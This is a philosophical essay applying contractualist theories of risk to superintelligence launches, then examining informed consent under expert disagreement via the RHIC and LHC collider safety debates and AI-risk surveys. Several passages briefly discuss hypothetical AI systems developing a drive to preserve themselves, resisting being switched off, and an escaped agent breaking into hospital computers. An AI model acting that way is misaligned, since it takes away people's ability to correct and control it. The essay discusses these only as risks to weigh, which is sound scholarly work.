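Frick prefers the chancy vaccine to the disabling one, and the disabling one to the selective one. His ranking doesn't depend only on the number of deaths, since the chancy and selective vaccines would each lead to about 1,000.

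Rüger supposes that a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The disabling vaccine gives every child 8, while the chancy vaccine gives every child a 99.9% chance of 10, an expected value of 9.99, so no child has any reason beforehand to prefer the disabling vaccine.

Each of the 1,000 identified children gets 0 with the selective vaccine and would get 8 with the disabling one. Each of the other children would lose only 2 if the doctors chose the disabling vaccine. A loss of 8 is a stronger objection than a loss of 2, so by this comparison the doctors should choose the disabling vaccine, even though 999,000 children would then spend their lives on crutches, and even if that number were 999 million.

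Knowing in advance who the victims will be therefore reverses the verdict. Frick distinguishes between knowing that someone will die and there being "someone whom we know will die".

### Judging by each person's prospects

Ex ante contractualists, including Frick, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar, judge a risky act by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. They discount a person's objection to a possible harm in proportion to how unlikely the harm is.

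Frick's main argument starts with one child, Ann. If she were the only patient and her doctor cared only about her interests, he would give her the chancy vaccine. If there were a second child in exactly the same position, giving her the same vaccine wouldn't make Ann worse off, and the same holds for each further child, up to a million. It would be strange if a choice that was right for every child separately became wrong because there were many of them. Afterwards, the doctor can tell even the parents of a child who died that he did what was best for her, given what he knew.

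The same reasoning permits many everyday risks. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, argues for the ex ante view partly because objections based on actual outcomes would make most public policy hard to justify. One of his examples is the rule that lets ambulances ignore traffic lights, which puts everyone in slightly more danger, but everyone also has a fair chance of needing an ambulance one day.

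Ex ante contractualists can permit a risk even when some of the people exposed to it get nothing in return. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Kumar's example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Jeb has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris. His objection to that chance is weaker than a traveller's objection to losing air travel, so the planes may fly. Kumar adds the conditions that the airlines take due care and compensate anyone they injure.

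Scanlon originally judged principles by their outcomes. He later moved to the ex ante view and credited Frick's work.

### Judging by what happens to people

Ex post contractualists think we should not discount a harm by its improbability when we know that someone will suffer it. Sophia Reibetanz imagines a village where 100 labourers are about to till a field containing one unexploded mine, which is certain to injure one of them seriously. Only you can remove it, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer has a 1% chance of being injured, so beforehand his objection is only a tenth as strong as yours, and on the ex ante view you may leave the mine where it is. Reibetanz answers that you know one labourer will suffer a harm ten times as bad as yours, and that not knowing which one is no reason to discount it.

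Rüger uses the vaccine case to make a similar objection. Suppose doctors have tested the children for the genetic trait and know that exactly 1,000 have it, but a computer failure has destroyed the list of names. As far as anyone can tell, every child now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so Frick must allow the selective vaccine. If a technician then recovers the list, Frick must forbid it again. Nothing about the vaccine or the children has changed, and Rüger thinks the doctors should reach the same decision with or without the names.

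Another of his cases shows that when we don't know who will be harmed, contractualists can end up adding up small harms to many people, which they wanted to avoid. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of heavy glass. You must choose between letting him kill the hostage behind ordinary glass and letting him shoot at the other 25, who would survive with minor disfigurements. If you can see that Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, contractualists say you must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being behind the ordinary glass. Suppose an unharmed life is worth 10, a disfigured life 9.5 and death 0. Each hostage's expected value is then 9.62 if the villain kills the one hostage and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so ex ante contractualists must let him kill the one. With few enough hostages the answer would be different, so whether someone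 dies depends partly on how many others would be spared a minor injury.

Some rules that look good beforehand are horrifying in practice. Scanlon's example was a rule that doctors should pick a few people at random for painful and dangerous experiments, even though everyone might gain on average from the medical advances. Frick replies that every stage of a policy must be justifiable to each person when it happens, and a doctor can't justify strapping down an unwilling subject by citing the odds she had before she was picked. This "decomposition test" rules out the experiments, but it doesn't resolve the case of the missing list of children, because nobody learns their names before the injections.

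Endörfer has a different objection, which he calls callousness. Suppose debris takes off Jeb's arm, and $500,000 would make up for it. If the chance of this was one in a million, a promise to pay him $500,000 if it happened was worth 50 cents beforehand. So if only prospects matter, the airlines could have paid Jeb 50 cents in advance and owed him nothing more after he lost his arm.

Judging by results, however, seems to forbid far too much. If ten million people live under flight paths and each has a one-in-a-million chance of injury, about ten will be hurt. Each of those ten has a stronger objection to allowing flights than a traveler has to taking the train instead. Suikkanen credits Sune Holm, who also defends the ex post view, with the reply that aviation saves lives too, so banning it would give other people equally serious objections. Endörfer adds that full compensation can remove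 an injured person's objection. He admits that nobody can compensate the dead, and accepts that some flight paths and speed limits may therefore be wrong.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) raises a further difficulty. In its example, every Californian will lose a little finger to a pollutant unless officials release a chemical that carries a one-in-forty-million risk of death for each resident. Across the state's 40 million people, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies. In a county of 450,000, the chance is about 1%. An ex post contractualist may have to say that the state must not release the chemical but that every county may, even though each resident faces the same risk whoever decides.

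### Mixed views

Suikkanen keeps the ex post perspective but adds another kind of objection. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's head and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain about the danger. People looking back on a policy can likewise object to the risk they lived under as well as the harm they suffered. A child with a paralysed leg can object to the paralysis and to having been certain to suffer it, while a child who died could have objected to her death and to having faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of it. If the objection to risk carries enough weight, the paralysed child's combined objection is stronger than that of the child who died, and the chancy vaccine is the right choice after all.

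Suikkanen says that some version of his view will match whatever verdicts turn out to be plausible, because versions can differ in how much weight they give this consideration. That protects the view from counterexamples, but it gives little guidance to someone who doesn't already know whether a risk is acceptable.

Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but changes what counts as a person's prospects. He distinguishes doomed victims from luckless ones. If a vaccine kills children with a certain gene, those children are doomed, because they were always going to die from it, whether or not anyone knows their names. If it kills through a random mutation, the victims are luckless, because each child really had a chance. Steuwer would discount the objections of the luckless but not those of the doomed. He would therefore side with Frick on the chancy vaccine, provided that the chance is real, and with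 Rüger on the selective vaccine and the missing list.

Steuwer supports the distinction with a story, which may not be true, about an air base in the Second World War. Pilots there had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Their commanders could have doubled the survival rate by sending half the pilots out with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and keeping the other half safe, but they refused. Steuwer thinks they were right not to send men to certain death, even if a lottery chose the men.

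### When everyone shares the same fate

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, so applying the vaccination cases to the launch of a superintelligence goes beyond what they argued. Contractualists who write about AI mostly ask how an AI system should behave. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) offers contractualism as a framework for alignment, and *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) adapts Scanlon's test for social robots and chatbots. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* comes closer, because it considers what contractualism implies for the claim that existential risk should come before all other causes. But it is about where to direct help, and failing to reduce a danger is different from creating one, as launching a superintelligence could.

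The chancy vaccine gives each child a separate chance of death. Suppose a launch worked the same way, with an independent 10% risk of death for each of eight billion people. About 800 million would die, and 7.2 billion would live on with better medicine. Each of the dead would have a powerful objection after the event, that the launch killed her so that others could live longer. An ex post contractualist would almost certainly forbid such a launch.

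An extinction-level risk is different because the deaths are correlated. In the simplest case, the launch kills either everyone or no one. Each person still has a 10% chance of death, and the expected number of deaths is still 800 million, but no one benefits from a launch that killed other people.

Steuwer discusses a risk with this structure. The government must stop a deadly pathogen, and it can do so only by a method that makes one man lose his leg or by releasing a gas over California. The gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing all 40 million residents. In another version, the gas is replaced by a giant roulette wheel that is certain to kill exactly one Californian. In both versions, each resident has a one-in-forty-million chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is one. An ex post contractualist can object to the wheel on behalf of whoever it kills.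 With the gas, even the worst-off Californian has only a one-in-forty-million chance of dying, so she has almost no objection on either the ex ante or the ex post view. Steuwer concludes that defenders of the ex post view have to permit the gas, and so can't treat equal expected losses equally.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, reaches a similar conclusion from within the ex post view. Suppose you must either fire a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at a person in front of you or destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because the person in front of you certainly exists and is owed a justification, while there may be nobody in the box to owe one to. On a natural extension of this argument, people alive today would take priority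 over future generations, who may never exist. Extinction would then count as a wrong to the eight billion people alive today, and the loss of everyone who might have come after them would hardly count.

Correlation thus removes the objection that some people die for other people's benefit. This makes a gamble with the whole species easier to justify to each person than causing the same expected number of deaths in a world that carries on, which is strange, because most of us would think the gamble is worse. A contractualist can reply that Scanlon's theory covers only what people owe to one another, and that the end of humanity is also bad for other reasons.

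The gas is also a poor precedent for AI in the size of its risk. A 10% risk is four million times larger than one in forty million, so each person has a serious objection to it even if no individual can be singled out as the victim. The risk from AI may also be imperfectly correlated across people. An AI that killed nearly everyone might spare the people with the best bunkers, and if they kept its benefits, the objection about winners and losers would apply again.

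Steuwer's distinction between the doomed and the luckless is hard to apply here. In his example, the gas turns toxic at random. A finished AI system may already have goals that will lead it to kill everyone, or it may not, and its makers don't know which. In that case we are all doomed or all safe, so even full information wouldn't show that some people have a stronger objection than others. Ex ante contractualists could still use the 10% estimate as each person's risk, but they couldn't tell the victims afterwards that they had been given a real chance of surviving.

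### Three people and one launch

People who face the same risk may not gain equally from taking it. Suppose a launch now has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise brings better medicine. A cancer patient has 2 years left without the launch and would have 30 if it succeeded. An accountant would go from 40 years to 60, and a farmer in Malawi from 40 to only 41, because little of the medicine would reach him. Waiting one year would cut the risk to 5%, and waiting three years would cut it to 1%, but by then the patient would have died.

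These figures are purely illustrative. They give the following life expectancies, in years:

| | No launch | Launch now | Launch in one year | Launch in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer patient | 2 | 27 | 28.6 | 2 |
| Accountant | 40 | 54 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Farmer | 40 | 36.9 | 39 | 40.6 |

The accountant's 54 years, for example, are 90% of 60. If the launch comes in a year, he has that year for certain and a 95% chance of another 59, so his expected total is 57.1 years.

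A life-expectancy calculation like Bostrom's would show that launching now beats never launching by about 12 years on average. But the farmer loses 3.1 years, because he faces the same 10% chance of death as the accountant and gains almost nothing from the launch. If a launch had to leave no one with worse prospects than they have without it, only launching after the three-year wait would be allowed.

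Ex ante contractualists don't always require that, as Jeb's case shows. They compare the strongest objection to each option. The patient would lose 25 years of life expectancy from never launching, and the farmer would lose 3.1 years from launching now, so the patient's objection prevails.

But all three people do better if the launch waits a year, so any of them could reject an immediate launch. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai for the general principle that people can reasonably reject a risk when a similar benefit is available at lower risk. This is a strong objection to racing, because a company that skips a year of safety work to beat a competitor leaves even a dying patient with worse prospects than waiting would.

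Waiting three years instead of one would improve the farmer's prospects by 1.6 years and the accountant's by 2.4, but the patient would lose her only chance. Her objection to the longer wait is far stronger than their objections to the shorter one, so the launch should go ahead after one year, even though it carries a 5% risk of extinction and leaves the farmer with worse prospects than if nobody had ever built the system.

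If we replace the accountant with another eight billion farmers, the verdict stays the same, because different people's objections aren't added together. One patient's hope of a cure would then justify a gamble with 400 million expected deaths.

Frick found this problem in a smaller case. A mining company can rescue Gareth, who is trapped underground, or spend the money on lowering the other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. With 100 other miners, rescuing Gareth means two more expected deaths, and Frick would rescue him. With a million, it means 20,000 more, but each miner's objection is no stronger. Frick concluded that contractualism has to give way at some point to other considerations, including the number of deaths. Steuwer likewise accepts a threshold beyond which the numbers override an individual's claim. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*,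 is more critical, arguing that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name and that the rest would prohibit all action if applied to ordinary risks.

The table may also exaggerate the patient's claim. It measures every objection in years of life, but Scanlon denied that wellbeing is the only measure of an objection's strength. Cancer will kill the patient if nobody acts, whereas the launch itself might kill the farmer, and most people think killing someone needs more justification than failing to save someone. The theory also leaves open how much more justification is needed.

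A fairer distribution would help more. If the launch after one year also guaranteed the farmer the accountant's 20 extra years, the farmer's life expectancy would rise from 39 to 57.1 and he would have reason to welcome the launch. When the companies could share the medicine at little cost, he can reasonably reject any plan that leaves him out. The guarantee has to be real, though, and it can compensate him only in advance, because Kumar's idea of compensating the victims fails if everyone is a victim.

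The ex post view makes little difference to these figures. If the launch happens now and succeeds, nobody is worse off than without it. If it fails, the farmer loses 40 years. Endörfer says that ex post contractualists need to forbid an uncompensable harm only when it is close to certain that someone will suffer it, and may otherwise discount it. A 10% chance of losing 40 years and a 90% chance of gaining one amount to an expected loss of 3.1 years, as before. On Suikkanen's version of the view, even if all goes well, the farmer can complain that somebody gambled with his life and that he gained only one year from it.

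### Thirty releases

AI companies could satisfy the comparison of objections with every release and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, and the companies release 30 models in quick succession. Each release has an independent 1% risk of extinction and adds five years to the lives of a different thirtieth of humanity.

Each release raises its beneficiaries' life expectancy by about 4.5 years and lowers everyone else's by about 0.4. Compared one to one, the beneficiaries always have the stronger claim, so each release goes ahead. After all 30, each person has benefited once and would live for 45 years if humanity survived. But the chance of surviving all 30 releases is only about 74%, which reduces life expectancy to about 33 years. Together, the releases cost everyone almost seven years of life expectancy, even though each one looked justifiable.

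The problem is worse than the accumulation of risk that undermined a fixed limit for each release, because here a different person's gain appears to justify the risk each time. James recognises a milder version, in which the risk of killing someone on one drive to the shops may be too small for the driver to consider, but the authority that sets traffic rules must consider thousands of such trips.

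Contractualists have a good answer in principle, since they assess general rules rather than single acts. Everyone could reject the rule "release a model whenever its benefit to someone exceeds the risk to anyone else". Frick's decomposition test isn't enough here, because it can rule out a policy with one bad stage, but a policy can pass at every stage and still be bad as a whole. Somebody therefore has to assess the whole series of releases, and a company that controls only its own is badly placed to do it.

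### Justification without asking

Justifiability to each person is an appealing substitute for consent because it keeps part of consent's value. A majority can't override the farmer's objection just by being large, and anyone who endangers him must justify the risk in a way that takes his position seriously. But the test is whether he could reasonably refuse the risk, even if he actually does refuse it, so he can't stop an airline or a vaccine without a good reason.

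It is also less vulnerable to Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts, because contractualists can agree with him that the justification comes from the reasons and that an imagined agreement adds nothing to them.

Steuwer stresses that an act has to be justifiable to a person, whether or not anyone has actually justified it to her. He imagines the US president addressing "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", whoever that is, and explaining why other people's objections outweighed hers. She may never hear the speech or know that it is about her, but on Steuwer's account this doesn't matter.

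Some critics think contractualists should require actual justification, reached through real dialogue. Zameska cites an argument for this by the philosopher Kim, but asks only that the act be justifiable to people who really exist. The critics' complaint is easy to understand, because a company could carry out the whole contractualist procedure in a meeting room, without the farmer present, and conclude that he had no reasonable objection. If he then objected, the company could tell him that he was being unreasonable.

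The restriction to general reasons makes this more likely. A woman who would give up any number of extra years to avoid gambling with her grandchildren's world may care more about avoiding that gamble than most people in her position do. An actual veto would protect her commitments whether or not others shared them, but under Scanlon's rules she has to restate them as reasons that anyone in her situation would have, and those reasons may leave out some of what she cares about.

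Contractualists can take account of a person's own say by treating its absence as a burden on her. Endörfer notes that people can reject some conduct whatever its consequences, for example because it threatens their autonomy. Nobody may fire a gun with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, even if he pays in full for the damage. Endörfer quotes Peter Railton's warning that compensation must not become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". By the same reasoning, the farmer could reject any rule that lets a private company risk his life without consulting him, even if the launch improved his prospects. Justifiability would then require consultation and could not replace it, though the consultation required may be weaker than a veto.

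The vaccination cases make the substitution look easier than it is. Frick's patients are young children, who can't give informed consent, so someone has to decide for them. They will also all die if nobody acts. About 5.6 billion of the people exposed to AI are adults who can decide for themselves, and most of them will still be alive next year if the companies pause to ask for their consent.

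## Informed consent when experts disagree: particle colliders and AI

Asking those adults for informed consent means telling them how large the risk is, but AI experts disagree widely about that. Physicists had an easier version of this problem in 1999, when they had to explain why a new particle collider on Long Island would not destroy the Earth.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

Brookhaven National Laboratory built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at record energies. Before it began operating, Walter Wagner asked in a letter to *Scientific American* whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a reassuring reply, but added that the collisions might conceivably produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of a new form of matter. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes the irony that his attempt to calm one fear seems to have started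 another. Wilczek had called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), reporters took up the story.

The danger would come from a negatively charged strangelet, which would attract the positively charged nucleus of an ordinary atom, absorb it, grow, and attract another. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculated that if nothing stopped this process, the Earth would shrink to a ball about 100 metres in radius.

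Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to assess the risk. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found that a disaster would require four unlikely conditions: strange matter would have to be stable, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and the lumps would have to be negatively charged. The physicists also cited the Moon's survival as evidence of safety. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused about 2 × 10²² collisions between iron nuclei there at RHIC's energies, compared with the 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned for RHIC over ten years.

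Dar and colleagues saw a gap in this evidence. A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving so fast that it would probably break up when it hit another nucleus, but one made in the collider might be almost at rest. So they looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and make them explode like supernovae, and astronomers see too few supernovae for this to happen often.

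The two teams' calculations imply these upper bounds on the chance of disaster during RHIC's ten-year run:

- Jaffe and colleagues: one in 50 billion, one in 500,000 or one in 100,000, depending on the assumptions
- Dar and colleagues: one in 50 million for a quick disaster, and one in 500,000 for one that takes up to a billion years.

Jaffe and colleagues saw "no reason to delay", and RHIC began running in 2000. The Earth's survival since then is only weak evidence for these bounds, because a planet that faced a one in 100,000 chance of destruction would almost certainly survive.

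### Shark attacks and 120 deaths

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) objected to how the physicists had reassured the public, though he did not argue that RHIC was dangerous. He stressed that the figures were bounds, not estimates, and that the true risk was zero if current theory was correct. But both teams had originally suggested that their bounds were reassuring enough without the theoretical arguments.

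Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about six billion. A chance of one in 50 million gives 120 expected deaths, and one in 100,000 gives 60,000. He thought no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the one-in-50-million bound, called the multiplication "absurd".

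A one in 50 million risk to each individual is comparable to a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. So a laboratory could accurately tell people that their own risk is no higher than that of a fatal shark attack, or that the bound allows for 120 expected deaths. Ex ante contractualists, who look at each person's prospects, would emphasise the comparison with shark attacks. Someone giving informed consent should hear both descriptions, because many people would react differently to them.

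Some of the reassurance was wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", but their bound allowed a risk of one in 500 million each year, which over that period is compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven reviewers wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they removed the claim and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. But the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked it to reconsider, whereas a surgeon who found a mistake like that in a consent form would have to ask the patient again.

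Nobody had agreed beforehand how small the risk had to be. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent derived a much stricter limit from British policy on radioactive waste, which limits the yearly risk of killing about five people to one in a million. A global catastrophe would kill six billion people, roughly a billion times as many, so a consistent policy would require a yearly risk below about one in 10¹⁵. Giving weight to future generations made his limit ten million times stricter still. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, discussed whether a risk might be acceptable if it was smaller than that of extinction from an asteroid. Kent replied that a natural danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable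 one.

He granted that an experiment's benefits might justify some risk, but said its defenders would then have to argue this openly instead of calling the risk negligible. He also wanted society to agree on limits well before any hypothetically risky experiment, and to involve experts who had no stake in it.

### CERN in court

Such experts were hard to find when CERN built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008. According to CERN, half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the argument for its safety kept changing:

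- In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might.
- In 2003 a CERN group replied that any such black holes would rapidly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that no experiment had confirmed.
- In 2004 a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work.
- In 2008 the resulting paper argued that the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see.

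All five members of CERN's safety group worked in its own theory division. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who had worked on a safety report, later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion", meaning that the evidence from cosmic rays had always settled the question. None of this means that the LHC was dangerous, but members of the public who relied on the reviews might still have wanted to know that the reviewers could have reached a different answer.

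Several opponents went to court. Wagner, who had written the letter about Brookhaven, sued in Hawaii with Luis Sancho in 2008. A federal judge dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, and in 2010 an appeals court ruled that a speculative fear of harm did not entitle Wagner to sue. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order an emergency halt. Germany's constitutional court rejected another complaint because it expressed a general distrust of physics without coherently explaining how a disaster could happen. None of these courts decided how much risk CERN was entitled to impose. Johnson thinks courts can and must evaluate such risks, and suggests they use qualitative reasoning because the experts' calculations are so hard to check.

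### When the argument might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a tiny estimate deserves less trust than it seems to. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance provided its argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the argument's being sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

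Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, which makes the overall risk about 1,000 times higher than the report's figure. Ord and colleagues think one in 1,000 may underestimate how often arguments fail, because up to 1% of biomedical papers might face retraction if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. At CERN itself, one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers and four engineering reviews had missed what the head of the laboratory that built it called a "very simple balance of forces".

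A safety case is less likely to be wrong if it rests on two independent arguments, since both would have to fail. RHIC's defenders relied on both the theory of strangelets and the survival of the Moon and stars, although Kent pointed out that these arguments weren't fully independent.

The correction also applies to AI. Suppose an expert puts the risk of extinction at 0.01%. A listener thinks there is a one in ten chance that the expert's reasoning is wrong, and that the risk is 5% if it is. Her own estimate should then be about 0.5%, which is 50 times higher than the expert's. Doubt about the reasoning also lowers very high estimates. If the expert says 95%, and she thinks there is a three in ten chance that the reasoning is wrong, with the same 5% risk if it is, her estimate should be 68%.

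### From 0.01% to 95%

Physicists mostly agreed that the colliders were safe and argued about how much proof they owed the public, whereas AI experts disagree about the danger itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it below 0.01%, while two other pioneers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, put it at 20% and 10–20% respectively. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, says 46%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky says more than 95%.

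These figures are hard to compare. Many experts gave no time frame, and "catastrophe" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control to AI. Some estimates assume that AI companies carry on as they are, while others allow for governments stepping in. The list also draws on Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, so it isn't a representative sample. A 2023 survey of AI researchers was much broader. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered one version of the survey's question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some gave very high figures.

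*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their familiarity with various technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI, then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

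Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

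Many respondents knew little about safety research. 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew the concept better were less likely to think the risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. That is possible, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers, who know these terms from their work, also account for some of the pattern. Because the response rate was only 10%, the survey is better evidence that the two outlooks exist than of how common each is.

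The passages, which included a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article for comparison, had no significant effect. If the experts disagree because they picture different kinds of machine, reading a page of argument is unlikely to make them agree.

### If the sceptics are right

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport again denies that the AI companies can build superintelligence. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", with attacks like those on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which he blames on reckless experiments at OpenAI. If he is right, there is no extinction-level risk to consent to, but consent would still matter for lesser dangers, such as an escaped agent that breaks into a hospital's computers.

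Predictions that AI will not soon be able to do something have often been wrong. Grey and Segerie describe a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by the following June. It scored 50.3%. Newport's argument is also about whether anyone can build a superintelligence, not whether one would be safe. If a company built one and asked permission to launch it, his main reason for dismissing the danger would no longer apply.

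In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), the computer scientist Sebastian Benthall complains that warnings about AI are too vague. He explains that risk analysts multiply the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. He argues that "AI" is too broad to be a hazard, and that the people giving the warnings seldom say how it would kill everyone. If it did so by helping someone design a virus, epidemiologists would know more about our vulnerability than AI researchers do. On this view, informed consent would require evidence from several sciences about particular routes to disaster. But no list of routes would be complete, because part of the fear is that a superintelligence would find one that nobody had thought of.

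The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, so most people assume that those who build AI must know best. His criticism is a good reason not to let AI companies write the information that people receive before deciding. It applies less well to Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

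Others reject the numbers altogether. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts them with the work of John Graunt, who in 1662 used parish records to work out that 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six, and whose sums anyone could check. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar point about forecasting. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but nobody has a clearly suitable set of past cases for human extinction.

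*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that decisions about risk often depend on imprecise and contested probabilities, and that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is one of the options. If the numbers are meaningless, they don't show that the risk is small. A company could not obtain informed consent by quoting a figure it knew was baseless, but it could tell people that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Some would still accept the risk, and others would reasonably refuse for that reason.

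### One limit and three estimates

Suppose a woman would accept at most a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for the benefits of a particular AI launch. Three experts give her estimates of 0.01%, 5% and 95%. Whether she consents depends on how she combines these estimates and on which experts the organisers invited. The last column adds two more experts who both say 0.01%.

| Rule | Three experts | Five experts |
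|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 0.01%: accept | 0.01%: accept |
| Median | 5%: refuse | 0.01%: accept |
| Geometric mean | 1.7%: refuse | 0.2%: accept |
| Ordinary average | 33%: refuse | 20%: refuse |
| Highest estimate | 95%: refuse | 95%: refuse |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three figures' product (or the fifth root for five figures), which limits the influence of a single high estimate. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when estimates range over several orders of magnitude, and calculates that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of catastrophe is below 3%. But a person's limit on acceptable risk applies to their total chance of dying. If someone were handed one of three guns at random, with a 0.01%, 5% and 95% chance of killing them, their risk would be the ordinary average, 33%, even though two of the guns are much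 safer than that.

The ordinary average is therefore the right rule if she thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct, but she doesn't have to think that. If she dismisses the 95% estimate, she can accept the launch if she is at least 80% confident that the 0.01% estimate is right rather than the 5% one. If she dismisses the 5% estimate instead, she will refuse if she thinks the 95% estimate has slightly more than a 1% chance of being right.

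To choose these weights sensibly, she needs to know why the experts disagree. The expert who says 0.01% may think the company's system is only a tool, or that it will never work well enough to be dangerous. The one who says 95% may assume it will soon outthink everyone and have goals its makers didn't intend. She could then ask what tests the company has run and whether anyone has managed to switch the system off when it resisted. An average alone would hide all of this, and a range alone would make a careful estimate look no better than a guess.

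### When doctors disagree

Medical specialists sometimes disagree about treatment. For early prostate cancer, for example, surgeons tend to favour surgery and radiotherapists tend to favour radiotherapy. Doctors don't usually average such opinions, and a good doctor tells the patient about the disagreement, explains what each treatment involves and how often it causes lasting harm, and offers a second opinion.

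British law once allowed a doctor to keep quiet about a risk if a responsible body of medical opinion would have done the same. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2015, in a case brought by Nadine Montgomery. She had diabetes, and her obstetrician hadn't told her of a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician thought serious harm to the baby was unlikely and women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. Montgomery's son was born with severe disabilities. Doctors must now disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant.

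By that standard, an AI company would have to disclose the risk of extinction even if its own scientists thought it negligible, because many respected researchers put it at 5% or more and almost anyone would consider that significant. It also couldn't withhold this on the grounds that people would refuse consent.

Doctors can usually consult records of earlier patients, and when specialists disagree about two treatments, they can run a trial in which some volunteers receive each one. AI developers have no records of earlier superintelligence launches, and they cannot run a comparable trial of the risk to humanity because there is only one human species.

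### An evening at Harvard

How people hear about the risk can also change their estimates. On 11 March 2026, Harvard hosted an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys before and after the event.

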